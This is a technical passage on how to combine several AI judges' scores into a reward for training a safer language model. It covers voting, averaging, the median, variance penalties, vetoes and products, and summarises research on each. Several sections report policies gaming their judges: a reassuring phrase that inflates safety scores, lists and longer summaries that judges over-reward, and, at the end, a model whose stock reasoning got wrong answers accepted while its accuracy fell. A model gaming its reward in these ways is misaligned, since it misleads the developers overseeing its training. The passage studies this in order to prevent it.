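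| Only one of the two (safe) | 9% | 7% |
| Neither (safe) | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the criteria catches more unsafe responses but causes more false alarms. Which approach is better depends on how common each kind of response is and how serious each kind of error is. The calculation does not apply if the judges disagree about what "operational detail" means, because then there is no agreed correct answer.

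Numerical rewards do not avoid the problem. List and Pettit's theorem covers yes/no judgments only, but averages can conflict in a similar way. Code each "yes" in the table as 1 and each "no" as 0. The average verdict is 1/3 unsafe. Multiplying the average answers to the two criteria gives $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. The difference is the covariance between the judges' answers:

$$\overline{DL} = \bar D\,\bar L + \text{Cov}(D, L),$$

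where $D$ and $L$ are a judge's answers on detail and on lack of context. Here the covariance is −1/9, because the judges who say "yes" to only one criterion choose different ones.

The order of the steps makes no difference if the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria and every judge uses the same weights. But a sum cannot express a rule that two features are harmful only in combination. Vetoes and products can express such rules. Their results can depend on the order, so the developer has to decide whether to apply them to each judge's answers or to the panel's averages.

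Raters can also agree that a conversation is unsafe without agreeing on why. In the DICES data, a rater's overall verdict is "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. Most raters could therefore call a conversation unsafe even if no single question had a majority of "yes" answers, so a developer would be wrong to read the overall verdict as agreement about a particular danger.

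### What the combined reward means

One interpretation is that the combined reward estimates a single quantity, the response's true safety. Disagreement between judges is then error, more accurate judges should get more weight, and adding a judge with independent errors improves the estimate. This interpretation is reasonable for a narrow question, such as whether a response contains a working password, but harder to defend for regulated advice, because Haiku and the other judges seem to have scored different things.

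The reward can also be a compromise between standards. If one judge gives the paracetamol response a 9 for accuracy and another gives it a 2 for offering medical advice, the average of 5.5 weights the two standards equally and does not estimate either judge's view. Training on such a reward may favour responses that satisfy no standard fully, such as vague medical advice that is less useful to the patient and still breaks the rule against giving it.

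The result of a compromise also depends on the form of the data. Many developers train a reward model on many people's comparisons between responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the data, such as the standard a person used. They prove that when there is hidden context, the usual training method ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one.

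Suppose three judges give one response scores of 7, 7 and 0 and another response scores of 6, 6 and 6. The second has the higher average (6 versus 4.67), but two of the three judges prefer the first, so the first has the higher Borda count. Pairwise comparisons record only which response each judge prefers, not that the third judge saw a severe danger in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also note that giving weight to extreme views can be dangerous, and in this example the score of 0 might be a false alarm.

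They tested their approach on a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless. Their model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, a ratio with the same form as a reliability coefficient. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. If a panel's reliability fell similarly when a developer added a group of judges, that would suggest that the new group uses a different standard.

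Mixing the standards had practical consequences. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
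| Both, using the low end of the predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from the better of two versions of the method. It penalises responses on which the two standards conflict, and does not require information about which standard each person used. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

A third interpretation is that the weights are a policy decision. The scores describe how well a response meets each standard, and the developer decides how much each standard should count. The developer can use more data to correct the scores, but not to determine whether the weights are right.

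Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on travel plans for groups. They separate estimation, which is how well a plan serves each traveller, from aggregation, which is how much each traveller's satisfaction counts. A judge that gives one overall score does both at once, and its implicit weights can change from one call to the next. In their model, the variance that this adds to the reward is

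$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma^2_\eta\,\text{Var}(u),$$

where $n$ is the number of travellers, $\sigma^2_\eta$ is the variance of each weight and $\text{Var}(u)$ measures how much satisfaction differs between travellers. If everyone is equally satisfied, changes in the weights have no effect.

The paracetamol response shows how this could affect safety scores. With scores of 9 for accuracy and 2 for compliance, raising accuracy's weight from 50% to 60% increases the reward from 5.5 to 6.2. If both scores were 6, the reward would not change. Unstable weights therefore matter most for responses that the two standards score very differently.

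Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by asking Gemini 3 Flash for both the weights and the satisfaction scores on reworded versions of the same plans. Changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores. With eight travellers, these changes typically moved a score by 14% of the standard deviation across versions of one plan, and by about 38% or more in one case in 20. Because this standard deviation comes from rewordings of one plan rather than from competing plans, the result does not show how often an advantage in training would change sign. Using equal weights with the same satisfaction scores reduced the variance across rewordings from 0.96 to 0.72.

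They recommend setting the weights based on the request, before the judge sees any response. A safety developer could do the same by having judges score accuracy, compliance and severity of harm separately, then combining the scores with weights chosen in advance. Each score would still be an estimate, and averaging several judges could make it more accurate. The developer would still have to justify the weights, because fixing them makes them stable but not necessarily fair.

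A developer who averages all the judges equally sets each standard's weight implicitly, through the number of judges that apply it. If one of six judges rejects all regulated advice, that standard gets a weight of 1/6. Adding two more judges that apply the same standard, perhaps to reduce noise, raises its weight to 3/8. To reduce noise without changing the policy, the developer can average the judges within each standard first and then apply the chosen weights to the standards.

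## Rules for combining the scores

Judges A and C scored response 3 at 9, and judge B scored it at 3. Whether training makes such responses more or less likely depends on the rule that turns the three scores into one reward.

| Rule | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Advantage of response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | +0.53 |
| Median | 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 | +1.09 |
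| Minimum | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 7.67 | 5.67 | 3.00 | 1.67 | −0.64 |
| The same, after removing severity | 7.75 | 5.75 | 5.92 | 2.92 | +0.19 |
| Mean, dropping any response whose scores differ by more than 5 points | 8 | 6 | dropped | 3 | 0 |
| Mean, with a veto for any score below 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Product of the scores, each divided by 10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0 |

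The mean ranks the responses 1, 3, 2, 4. The median ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, and the minimum ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4. Each rule suits a different kind of judge error.

### Mean, median and minimum

For $k$ judges with scores $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the mean is

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} X_j.$$

Averaging the scores works well if the judges are about equally accurate and their errors are independent and as often too high as too low. But part of every large error remains in the average. If the policy finds a phrase that makes one of three judges give a 10 instead of a 4, the reward rises by two points even though the other judges' scores stay the same.

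The median is the middle score, so a single extreme score has little effect on it. It suits a panel in which most judges are right about any given response. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice, uses the median of three judges. Its developers point out that when two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0, the mean is a value that no judge chose. With the median, however, a lone objection in a safety panel has no effect on the reward, even if the objecting judge is the only one to recognise the danger.

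The minimum, $R = \min_j X_j$, protects against overrating as long as at least one judge does not overrate the response. But a single judge that is too strict can lower the score, so false alarms accumulate as judges are added. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and the errors are independent, a panel of three flags 14% of safe responses and a panel of ten flags 40%.

The median and the minimum also depend on the judges' severity. In the example, the minimum is always judge B's score and the median is always judge A's. Under either rule, replacing the other two judges with any that keep the same order of severity would not change the combined score.

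*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with reward models that learn from comparisons. Such a model learns only how responses to the same prompt differ, so its scores for that prompt can all shift by any constant. If the constants differ between models, the median and minimum of their scores are meaningless. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores towards zero.

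### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Another rule subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the mean:

$$R = \bar X - \lambda D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(X_j - \bar X)^2.$$

The reason for subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance of the judges' scores is that judges tend to disagree about responses that some of them have overrated. With $\lambda = 0.5$, response 3 loses 4 points because its variance is 8, while responses 1 and 2 lose only 0.33 each.

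Much of that variance comes from severity. Let $b_j$ be judge $j$'s severity and $u_{ij}$ what remains of its deviation from the panel's mean for response $i$. Then

$$D_i = \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(b, u_i) + \text{Var}(u_i).$$

For response 3, the three terms are 2.17, 3.67 and 2.17. $\text{Var}(b)$ is the same for every response, so group centring cancels it, but the covariance term remains. That term is large for response 3 because the judge that objected is also the strictest. For responses 1 and 2 it is −2, which makes the judges appear to agree more than they do.

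Removing each judge's severity before calculating the penalty gives rewards of 7.75, 5.75, 5.92 and 2.92. Responses 2 and 3 swap places in the ranking, and response 3's advantage changes from −0.64 to +0.19, so GRPO would make such responses more likely instead of less likely. A developer should therefore correct for severity before penalising disagreement.

The severity correction needs many scored responses. Judge B's average includes its 3 for response 3, so the correction treats part of B's objection to that response as general severity. If the developer estimated severity from only the other three responses, response 3 would get 5.07 and response 2 would get 5.96, which reverses their order again. A single score has much less effect on an average over thousands of responses.

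Even after the correction, the penalty also applies to disagreement caused by a high score. With $\lambda = 0.5$, raising a score that is already more than one point above the mean therefore lowers the reward. If judge A had given response 3 an 8 instead of a 9, the response's uncorrected reward would have risen from 3.00 to 3.22. With $\lambda$ above 0.75, response 3 would rank below response 4, although every judge scores response 3 higher.

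The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the scoring scale. Dividing all the scores by 10 divides their variance by 100, so $\lambda = 0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 10 is equivalent to $\lambda = 5$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One expression for three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) gives a four-step derivation of the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single pessimistic expression.

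1. Treat the reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. For a panel, each judge's score has probability $1/k$.
2. Imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible.
3. Charge the adversary $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and $p$, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The reward used in training is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:
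$$R_\beta = \min_Q\big\{E_Q[X] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$
4. Solve for $Q$. The adversary gives each score a probability proportional to $e^{-X_j/\beta}$, so
$$R_\beta = -\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-X_j/\beta}\Big).$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change the distribution and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. Between these extremes, the expression expands to

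$$R_\beta = \bar X - \frac{D}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the scores are. Stopping after the variance term gives the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. This is exact if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, because all the later terms are then zero.

A penalty of half the variance corresponds to $\beta = 1$. For response 3, the adversary then assigns 99.5% of the probability to judge B's score. The expected score falls to 3.03 and the adversary's penalty adds 1.06, for a total of 4.09. The table compares the exact expression with the variance penalty for the original scores.

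| $\beta$ | Exact expression, responses 1 to 4 | Variance penalty, responses 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 8, 6, 7, 3 | 8, 6, 7, 3 |
| 4 | 7.92, 5.92, 5.92, 2.67 | 7.92, 5.92, 6.00, 2.67 |
| 1 | 7.69, 5.69, 4.09, 1.96 | 7.67, 5.67, 3.00, 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 7.48, 5.48, 3.55, 1.54 | 7.33, 5.33, −1.00, 0.33 |
| Approaching 0 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | Falls without limit |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the variance penalty gives response 3 a reward of −1, although no judge scored it below 3. The exact expression never gives a response a reward below its lowest score, and it never ranks a response below one that every judge scored lower.

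Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small panels. They argue that small panels give too few scores to estimate the later terms, and that even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five judges. This argument applies if the judges are a sample from a larger set. If the panel is fixed, the exact expression requires no estimation and no more computation than the variance penalty, so it is the safer choice when scores differ widely.

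The result is mathematical and was not tested in a training experiment. It shows that choosing among the three rules amounts to deciding how misleading the panel's scores might be. No value of $\beta$ corrects an error that all the judges share, because the adversary can only choose among the scores they gave. The derivation also doesn't address severity, which the developer still has to remove before combining the scores.

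### Weighting judges by their errors

If some judges are more accurate than others, or some make nearly the same errors, equal weights waste information. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the judges' errors and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Suppose each judge's errors have a variance of 1, the errors of judges A and C have a correlation of 0.8, and judge B's errors are independent of both. Judges A and C then get weights of 26% each and judge B gets 47%. The variance of the combined error falls only from 0.51 to 0.47. Response 3 gets 6.16, still above response 2's 5.79, but by less than under equal weights.

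The rule requires the covariance of the errors, which a developer can estimate only with an outside check or further assumptions. Using the covariance of the scores instead would minimise all variation in the reward, including variation from real differences in safety. With the example's twelve scores, the weights would be −2.33, −0.33 and 3.67, and the rewards would be 12, 10, 11 and 11. Response 4, which every judge ranks last, would receive a higher reward than response 2.

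Negative weights can also be optimal when the error covariances are correct. With two judges, the noisier one gets a negative weight if the correlation between their errors exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. Training would then reward the policy for lowering that judge's score. Afrin and Shihab avoided this in their experiment by allowing only weights of zero or more.

### Experiments with the rules

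Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on panels of five reward models, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, both to label the training data and to measure the true quality of the results. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

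In the first experiment, the panel was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Performance was about 30% better than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 75% better when they were noisy. With noisy labels, however, picking from more responses by their mean score eventually lowered the true quality of the response chosen. This did not happen when the panel's scores were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty.

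In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs, using five fine-tuning seeds per run. Panels of models from different pretraining runs did better than panels from a single run. When the largest reward models chose summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate over the original policy was 90% for panels from different runs, 87.3% for panels from a single run, and 85.3% for individual models.

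The choice of rule mattered less. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on the Reddit task. No rule prevented errors that all the judges shared. A panel trained to reward helpfulness led the policy to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. A panel trained on summary quality led the policy to double the length of its summaries.

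Calibration can matter more than the number of judges. *EvoLM* (2026), a method that trains a model along with the rubrics for grading it, compares five ways to combine five small judges. Averaging scored 37.9% on a test of rubric quality, against 46.2% for the best of the five. A rule that penalises disagreement produced the best trained model, but adding judges did not improve the training signal over a single judge. The researchers say that averaging judges with different calibration destroys the ranking. A judge that is consistently harsh or lenient shifts every average by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Differences in scale are a likelier cause, because they change how much each judge counts towards the average.

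Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on a panel of five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, and each rule picked one. Fitting some of the rules took separate problems, which left 120 for the test. For 44 of these, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, so the highest possible score was 44.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
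|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE (adjusts for hidden factors that affect several judges) | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Variance penalty | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

The three highest-scoring rules beat the mean by one problem, and no rule was clearly different from it. The rules differed more in how much they overrated the answers they selected. The best single judge overrated its choices significantly more than the mean did, and only covariance weighting did no worse than the mean.

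Five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one, averaged over all possible panels (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The test covered one easy-to-check task, used a policy that solved only 3% of the problems, and involved selection without training. The results give no reason to prefer a complicated rule to the mean, but the test is too small to show that the rules are equivalent.

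### Confidence weighting and dropping

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues combine two rules that treat each response differently, in a method they call RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles).

Confidence weighting gives more influence to a judge that is sure of its rating. Each judge rates a response from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probability $p_j(m)$ that the judge assigned to each possible rating $m$. It then calculates the judge's expected rating $E_j$, the variance $V_j$ of those probabilities, and a weight $c_j$:

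$$E_j = \sum_{m=1}^{5} m\,p_j(m), \qquad V_j = \sum_{m=1}^{5}(m-E_j)^2 p_j(m), \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}.$$

The reward is the weighted average of the expected ratings, divided by 5:

$$R = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Weighting judges by their certainty assumes that they are less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose one judge is certain of a 5, while another is split evenly between 1 and 5 because it suspects a hidden danger. The unsure judge's expected rating is 3, but it gets only a fifth of the other's weight, so the reward is 0.93 instead of the 0.80 that equal weights would give. If the danger is real, the mistaken judge has more influence than the one that suspected it. The weights also change between responses, so a judge's constant severity no longer cancels when responses are compared. This rule can't be applied to the example with four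 responses because that example has no rating probabilities.

The second rule drops a response from the update if the judges' ratings differ too much. The spread is

$$d_i = \frac{\max_j X_{ij} - \min_j X_{ij}}{\text{highest possible score} - \text{lowest possible score}}.$$

If $d_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method replaces the response's reward with the mean reward of the responses it keeps, which gives the response an advantage of zero. This is reasonable if the average of widely different ratings is too unreliable to learn from.

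With $\tau = 0.3$, Liu and colleagues' choice for medicine, the rule would drop responses 3 and 4 in the example. It would drop response 4 because the judges differ about how bad it is, even though they all rank it last. Response 2 would then have an advantage of −1.41 and response 4 an advantage of 0, so training would discourage the safer response but not the worst one. If the developer removed severity first, the rule would drop only response 3.

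### How RaRE performed

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and science questions, with eight responses to each prompt. They first used each of five judges alone to supply the reward, in separate runs with the same rubrics, and then used panels of two judges. They tested the medical models on 3,931 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against rubrics.

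GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in this test, although it had also been a judge in some of the training runs. The researchers therefore regraded many of the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, which had no part in training.

| Judges used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.9 | 29.0 |
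| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, full RaRE | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Changing the judge moved the score by up to 4.3 points. Using the plain average of two judges gave a score between those from using each judge alone. Full RaRE beat the best single judge by 2.5 points, or by 2.3 when the outside grader did the scoring. Its judge calls cost $4.46 for a training run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone, which scored 33.5.

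The comparison between RaRE and the plain average is less clear because they used different pairs of judges. For Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping raised the score by 4 points, but the outside grader rated the result lower than DeepSeek alone. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, a plain average with dropping scored only 29.5, less than either judge alone. Confidence weighting without dropping was also slightly worse than either judge, and only the two rules together produced an improvement.

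Small changes to the method changed the results. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, training with Gemini and DeepSeek as judges gave a score of 31.4 without dropping any responses, 33.0 with a threshold of 0.30 and 27.3 with a threshold of 0.35. The 0.35 threshold dropped only 2% of responses, which seems too few to explain a loss of four points, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The published intervals for HealthBench do not cover this variation. Replacing the confidence formula with the probability of the judge's most likely rating reduced RaRE's score on the subset from 33.6 to 21.4, below the untrained model's 26.6.

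RaRE scored 41.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge and 36.3% for the plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek. Its lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant across five training runs. None of the experiments tested safety or a panel with more than two judges.

### What dropping does to borderline cases

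Judges usually agree about a plain refusal or a complete recipe for a poison, but they are more likely to disagree about a detailed answer that could help either a student or a poisoner. If the developer drops disputed responses, the policy trains mostly on clear cases, and its behaviour on borderline cases depends on how it generalises from the clear ones.

Dropping a response also differs from penalising it. If two of three judges always miss a certain kind of harm, the third judge's correct objections only get the responses dropped, so training never directly discourages that harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem the others miss.

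Their logs contain a similar case from medical ethics. The rubric required the answer to respect a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued for overriding the refusal. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. Dropping the response prevented GPT-4o-mini's mistaken score from reinforcing it, but also discarded DeepSeek's justified low score.

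In four additional runs with these judges, the rule dropped 25% of 25,600 responses because of such disagreements, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Much of what the rule treated as uncertainty was therefore a predictable difference in strictness, which a developer could have tried to correct first.

Dropping items on which ratings disagree also removes the hardest cases from the test, so evidence that it improves accuracy can be misleading. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combines a judge's ratings under different wordings of its instructions. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the ratings matched produced higher correlations with human scores than averaging the ratings did.

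| Dataset | Average, all items | Only items with a majority rating | Majority rating, or the average if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The last column shows the correlation with the disputed items restored. On two of the three datasets, it is lower than the correlation for a plain average, so the apparent gain there came from leaving those items out.

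A developer who drops disputed responses should record how many come from each subject and have people label a sample of them. If most of the objections raised by only one judge turn out to be correct, the developer should penalise those responses instead of dropping them.

### Vetoes and products

Under a veto, one objection is enough to remove the reward. If $H$ is a score for helpfulness or general quality, and $v_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ passes the response and 0 when it objects, then

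$$R = H\prod_{j=1}^{k}v_j.$$

A veto suits requirements that a response must meet however good it is otherwise, provided the judges rarely flag acceptable responses. It also means that a response passes only if it meets the strictest judge's standard.

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) argue in *The Perfect Blend* against adding helpfulness and harmlessness scores with fixed weights. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness might work for ordinary requests but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method uses a form of veto, in which a response fails if any one of several judges finds that it breaks a requirement. One version of the training algorithm makes passing responses with high rewards more likely and failing ones less likely.

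The judges can include one that flags refusals of harmless requests, which counteracts a safety veto's tendency to encourage refusals. The method beat standard reinforcement learning on several benchmarks, including by 12.5% on Arena-Hard. But it also used different judges and training settings for each kind of task, so the results do not isolate the effect of the veto.

A veto can also leave GRPO without a learning signal. If every response in a group breaks a rule, they all get 0, even if one contains a vague hint and another a complete recipe. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends that GRPO rewards preserve partial credit and differ whenever the responses differ in quality. In the running example, a veto for scores below 5 gives responses 3 and 4 the same reward, although every judge prefers response 3.

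When the scores are multiplied, a minor or borderline violation reduces the reward without removing it. Yuan and colleagues combined helpfulness and safety this way for GPT-5 ($R = h \times s$). Their helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative, so the policy can earn a high reward without answering a dangerous question directly.

OpenAI compared this approach with training the model to refuse, using two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Automated graders found that its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. The new model was also trained on different examples before reinforcement learning, so multiplying the scores may not account for all of the improvement.

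Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores makes sense only if both scales have a meaningful zero. With a product, a judge's overall strictness can also change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose a borderline response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a careful refusal scores 0.4 and 1. Their rewards are 0.45 and 0.40. If the safety judge scored both responses 0.2 lower, the rewards would be 0.27 and 0.32, and the refusal would rank higher. With a sum, both rewards would fall by 0.2, so the comparison would not change.

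Multiplying scores from judges that all measure safety is harder to justify, because it counts the same evidence several times. In the running example, the product of response 3's scores is almost half that of response 1's, and response 3's advantage happens to be zero.

### When one objection should decide

Whether a lone objection should override the other judges depends on how likely it is to be right and on the cost of each kind of mistake. If $p$ is the probability that the objection is correct, $c_M$ is the cost of rewarding a harmful response and $c_F$ is the cost of penalising a safe one, the objection should decide when

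$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

In the earlier example, 1% of responses are harmful, and the severe-harm judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Suppose it flags a response that two general judges pass, and that all three judges' errors are independent.

| The general judges | Probability that the lone objection is correct |
|---|---|
| Each passes 50% of harmful and 98% of harmless responses | 19% |
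| Each passes 98% of both | 48% |

In the second case, the general judges cannot detect this kind of harm, so their approval is not evidence of safety. If rewarding a harmful response is ten times as bad as penalising a safe one, the objection should determine the score whenever $p$ is above 9%, which is true in both cases. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the objection should not determine the score in either case.

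A veto is most appropriate for a severe harm that one judge is specially equipped to recognise, such as working instructions for a weapon. It is a poor choice for tone or missing disclaimers, where mistakes do less harm and the other judges are just as qualified. The developer can also have several judges assess the same severe harm and apply the veto only when most of them find it. This reduces vetoes caused by one judge's false alarm, and the general judges still cannot outvote the finding.

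## What training does to a panel

Suppose four responses are equally safe, and a panel's average scores for them are off by +2, 0, −1 and −1 points. These errors average zero across the four responses, but a developer who keeps the highest-scoring response keeps the one that the panel overrates by two points. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it reinforces overrated responses as well as safe ones.

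### Choosing the highest score

Afrin and Shihab calculate how large this effect can be when a developer samples $K$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest panel average. Let $z_k$ be the panel's average error on response $k$, leaving out severity, which is the same for every response. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, in the sense that for every number $t$

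$$E\big[e^{tz_k}\big] \le e^{t^2v/2}.$$

If the errors are normal, $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error, but it can be much larger than that if the panel occasionally makes a very large error. Deriving the bound takes four steps, with $t$ positive.

1. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:
$$e^{tE[\max_k z_k]} \le E\big[e^{t\max_k z_k}\big].$$
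2. The largest of $K$ positive numbers is at most their sum:
$$E\big[e^{t\max_k z_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}E\big[e^{tz_k}\big] \le Ke^{t^2v/2}.$$
3. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives
$$E\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}.$$
4. This is true for every positive $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$. The result is
$$E\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

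The selected response's error is at most the largest error in the sample, so apart from severity, the panel overstates that response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. The selected response may also be worse than the best one available. The difference in quality is at most the largest error minus the smallest, so it averages at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

The table gives the bound when each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with every other judge's.

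| Panel | $v$ | Best of 32 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Three judges | 0.6 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Infinitely many judges | 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.35 |

Increasing the panel from three judges to infinitely many lowers the bound by only 18%, because the error the judges share remains. Searching over 32 times as many responses raises the bound by only 41%.

The bound is an upper limit. If 32 responses were equally safe and their scoring errors were normal and independent, the three-judge panel would overrate the winner by about 1.6 points on average. The overstatement is smaller when the responses differ in quality, because a high score then partly reflects real quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its own bound.

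The same study also compared one real reward model with a panel of four, using a separate model to measure quality. For the highest-scoring of 32 responses, the panel reduced the overstatement in the score by 33% with one response generator and 46% with another, but it reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. The comparison is rough because it used one panel of each size, but a panel may make the winning score more accurate without choosing a much better response.

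### When the policy changes

The bound applies only while the errors follow the same distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that uses earlier scores to propose new responses, as long as the errors still average zero and satisfy the same inequality at every step. They say the bound does not cover a policy that changes with its reward, because training can break this condition.

Suppose a reassuring phrase adds 3 points to a panel's average score without making a response safer, and the policy uses it in one response in 1,000. The phrase raises the panel's average error by 0.003 points, and a sample of 32 responses has about a 3% chance of containing it. Reinforcement learning makes the phrase more likely each time it earns a reward. If the phrase eventually appears in every response, it raises the average error by 3 points.

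Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse where such training leads. They consider a policy that maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best possible policy gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

so an error of 3 points multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{3/\beta}$. If all responses would otherwise get the same score, the optimal policy uses the reassuring phrase in 2% of responses when $\beta$ is 1, in 29% when it is 0.5 and in 99% when it is 0.25. A weaker penalty for drifting lets the same error do much more damage.

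They also prove a result for a developer who draws $n$ judges at random from a population and trains on their average score. As $n$ grows, the true quality of the optimal policy approaches that of the policy that is optimal for the population's average score, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The population's optimal policy is the intended one if the judges' errors average out on every response, but if the judges share a bias, it is the policy that the bias favours, and adding judges makes that outcome more certain. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and GRPO fell well short of it in the researchers' experiments, which did not test panels.

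*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a panel that failed in this way during training. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. One of the four was the policy itself, and the others came from different developers. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The same thing had happened when the policy was the only judge. The panel made the reward curve smoother, but the policy found stock lines of reasoning that led most of the judges to accept wrong answers.

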